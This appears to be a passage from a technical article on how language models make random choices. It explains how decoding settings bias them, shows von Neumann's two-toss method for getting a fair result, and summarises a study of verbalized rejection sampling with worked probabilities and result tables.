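Neither repair makes a model's coin tosses fair, because both aim to match confidence with accuracy over many questions. Calibration-aware fine-tuning can't learn from a coin toss, which has no correct answer. It might still make the tosses more even as a side effect, but both groups tested only questions with correct answers. The method of Luo and colleagues produces a temperature, which can't make unequal probabilities of heads and tails equal.

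### Decoding settings that add bias

Sampling at $T = 1$ with no cutoffs reproduces the model's own probabilities, but the usual settings change them. Gu and colleagues list the recommended values for Qwen3 as a temperature of 0.6, a top-p cutoff of 0.95 and a top-k cutoff of 20. At $T = 0.6$, a 55/45 coin becomes 58/42 and a 98/2 coin becomes 99.85/0.15.

A top-p cutoff of 0.95 removes the least likely action if the model gives it a probability of 4%, even when 4% is exactly right. If the software applies the temperature before the cutoff, as common libraries do, $T = 0.6$ turns a 90/10 choice into 97.5/2.5, and the cutoff then removes the less likely action. Together, these two settings remove the less likely of two actions whenever its original probability is below about 15%.

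A top-k cutoff of 20 matters when there are many options. If a model chooses among 100 single-token options, 80 of them can never come up, even if the model gives all 100 the same probability.

A developer who runs an open model can turn all of this off. Users of hosted models often can't, and some recent reasoning models don't let users change the temperature at all, as Misaki and Akiba point out in *String Seed of Thought* (2025).

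### Drawing twice

John von Neumann described in 1951 how to get a fair result from a coin with an unknown bias. The method is to toss the coin twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and otherwise ignore both and start again.

Suppose the coin lands heads with probability $p$. Heads followed by tails has probability $p(1-p)$, and tails followed by heads has probability $(1-p)p$. These are equal, so the result is exactly fair whatever $p$ is. A pair of tosses gives a result with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the average number of tosses is

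$$\frac{2}{2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

For a language model, each toss is a separate call with the same prompt. The method doesn't require measuring the bias or knowing whether it comes from sharpening or from a new preference. But if the bias is strong, the method needs many calls, and the temperature then has a large effect on how many. The table shows the average number of calls for one fair toss, assuming that the model always answers heads or tails and that no cutoff removes the rarer side.

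| Probability of heads at $T = 1$ | Calls at $T = 0.6$ | Calls at $T = 1$ | Calls at $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.91 | 49 | 12 | 4.9 |
| 0.98 | 658 | 51 | 7.0 |
| 0.999 | about 100,000 | 1,001 | 18 |

A higher temperature can't make the coin fair, but it lets von Neumann's method finish in far fewer calls. The method never finishes at temperature 0, or when a top-p cutoff removes one side. At GPT-4o's odds of about 2.5 million to 1 on the 70/30 prompt, it would need about 2.5 million calls for one fair toss.

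A prompt with more options can reduce the number of calls needed. The program could ask for a digit from 0 to 9 in two separate calls and check which digit is larger, starting again if they are equal. Both orders of any two digits are equally likely, so this also gives a fair toss. Even with the strongly biased Think version of Olmo 3, the two digits differ 48.6% of the time, so a fair toss would take about four calls on average.

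Fair tosses can also produce uneven odds. The absent-minded driver should continue with probability 2/3. Two fair tosses have four equally likely results, so he can continue on two of them, exit on the third and start over on the fourth. This takes about 2.7 tosses on average.

Von Neumann's method requires the bias to be the same in both calls. If the model outputs heads with probability 0.6 in the first call and 0.7 in the second, heads then tails has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and tails then heads has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The method would return heads only 39% of the time. The bias could change if the prompts mention which draw they are for, or if the provider updates the model between the calls.

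### Several draws in one conversation

The draws must also be independent, which rules out making them all in one conversation. A model's next-token probabilities depend on the text so far, including its earlier draws.

Gu and colleagues measured this dependence by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for digits from 0 to 9. When each prompt included all the earlier draws, the digits were roughly uniform overall, but the model tended to avoid recently drawn digits. When the prompt included only the last draw, the model did much worse and mostly alternated between low digits (1 and 2) and 7.

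They also asked for 1,024 values in one answer. The models often gave the wrong number of values, and some answers repeated a pattern every ten values. Even the first value was biased across many answers. Values can occur about equally often and still follow a predictable order, as in the sequences that West and Potts got from tuned models.

Von Neumann's method fails under such dependence. Suppose the model's first toss is heads with probability 0.9, and the second is the opposite of the first with probability 0.9. Heads then tails has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and tails then heads has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The method returns heads 90% of the time, the same as the first toss. It reproduces the first toss's bias whenever the model is equally likely to switch after heads and after tails. GPT-4o's balanced lists of two tosses are an extreme case, because the method would accept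 every list and return its first toss.

Separate calls avoid this because no call has the others in its context, and the sampler uses new random numbers each time. If the developer fixes the same seed for every call, the two answers will always match and the method will never finish.

Independence also means that neither call has access to the other's answer, so something outside them has to collect both answers, compare them and start again when they match. An ordinary program can do this, and so can an agent that can start copies of itself. A program that can do it can usually generate random numbers too, so von Neumann's method will rarely be the easiest choice. A model that has to decide within a single conversation, without tools, can't use it at all.

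### A coin from outside, with the model as a filter

*Flipping Against All Odds* introduces verbalized rejection sampling, which adapts a classical statistical method to a language model. An ordinary program draws a candidate, 0 or 1, with equal probability. The prompt gives the model the candidate, the 50/50 odds it was drawn with, and the target probabilities. The model reasons about whether to accept the candidate, then answers T to accept or F to reject. If the answer is F, the program draws another candidate and asks again.

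For the results to match the target, the model should accept a candidate $x$ with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ is its target probability, $Q(x)$ is the probability with which the program proposes it (always 0.5 here), and $M$ is the largest value of $P/Q$ over the two candidates. Suppose the target is 70% ones, so $M = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4$. The model should accept every 1, and accept a 0 with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5) = 0.43. Of 100 candidates it then keeps about 50 ones and 21 zeros, which is 70% ones.

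The experiment covered 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 accepted samples for each, and four ways of wording the target. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target, calculated from the reported sums.

| Model | Asking for a sample directly | Verbalized rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.196 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.208 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.201 | 0.066 |
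| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.201 | 0.054 |

Even a perfect sampler would miss by about 0.03 on average with only 100 samples per target, so three of the four models came fairly close. When the prompt asked for a sample directly, the results were very sensitive to wording. For Llama, the average distance was 0.25 when the prompt stated only the probability of 1, and 0.12 with the best wording, which stated both probabilities. The best wording differed between models. Asking for longer reasoning helped Llama slightly and had no consistent effect on GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5.

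For a fair coin, the formula gives an acceptance probability of 1 for both candidates, so the model accepts everything and the result is the program's own coin toss. The fairness comes entirely from outside the model. This makes the results less surprising, since models are bad at random choices and would otherwise have to accept some candidates at random.

With uneven odds, the model has to make a random choice only about the less likely candidate, and the outside coin reduces the effect of its errors. In the 70/30 example, if the model accepts zeros with probability 0.53 instead of 0.43, it returns ones 65% of the time, so an error of 0.10 in the acceptance probability causes an error of about 0.05 in the result. This protection weakens as the target becomes more extreme. The researchers prove that the worst-case error is smaller than with direct sampling as long as the acceptance probability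 is off by less than the ratio of the smaller target probability to the larger one, which is 0.43 for a 70/30 target but only 0.02 for 98/2. The proof assumes that the model would be off by at most the same amount when it samples directly.

To test whether the prompt alone explained the improvement, the researchers removed the program's coin. They always proposed a 1 and treated the model's decision to accept or reject it as the random draw. Llama's average distance was 0.117, better than when it was asked directly but about twice as large as with the full method. GPT-4.1 nano got worse, at 0.264. The program's coin therefore accounts for much of the improvement.

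In one published log, Llama failed at the remaining random choice. The target was 75% ones and the candidate was 0. Llama correctly calculated an acceptance probability of one third, then rejected the candidate because one third is less than one half. If it did this every time, the program would output only ones.

According to the paper, the proposals don't have to be random, because the program could submit half the prompts with a 1 and half with a 0. That would be enough to match the target proportions, for example in a simulated survey, but not enough against an opponent. With a 50/50 target the model accepts every proposal, so anyone who knew the order of the proposals could predict every result.

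If a program supplies the randomness anyway, it can give the model a random number and let the model work out the choice. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. To choose a digit, the models divided that range into ten equal parts and returned the digit for the part containing the number. This step has a correct answer, so the model doesn't have to randomize. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the kind of test that every decoding setting had failed, but the 1.7-billion-parameter version did not.

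Other methods also avoid relying on the model's raw probabilities for the options. Developers can train the model on target distributions, give it a random number generator, or use Misaki and Akiba's technique, in which the model writes a random string and computes its choice from that string.
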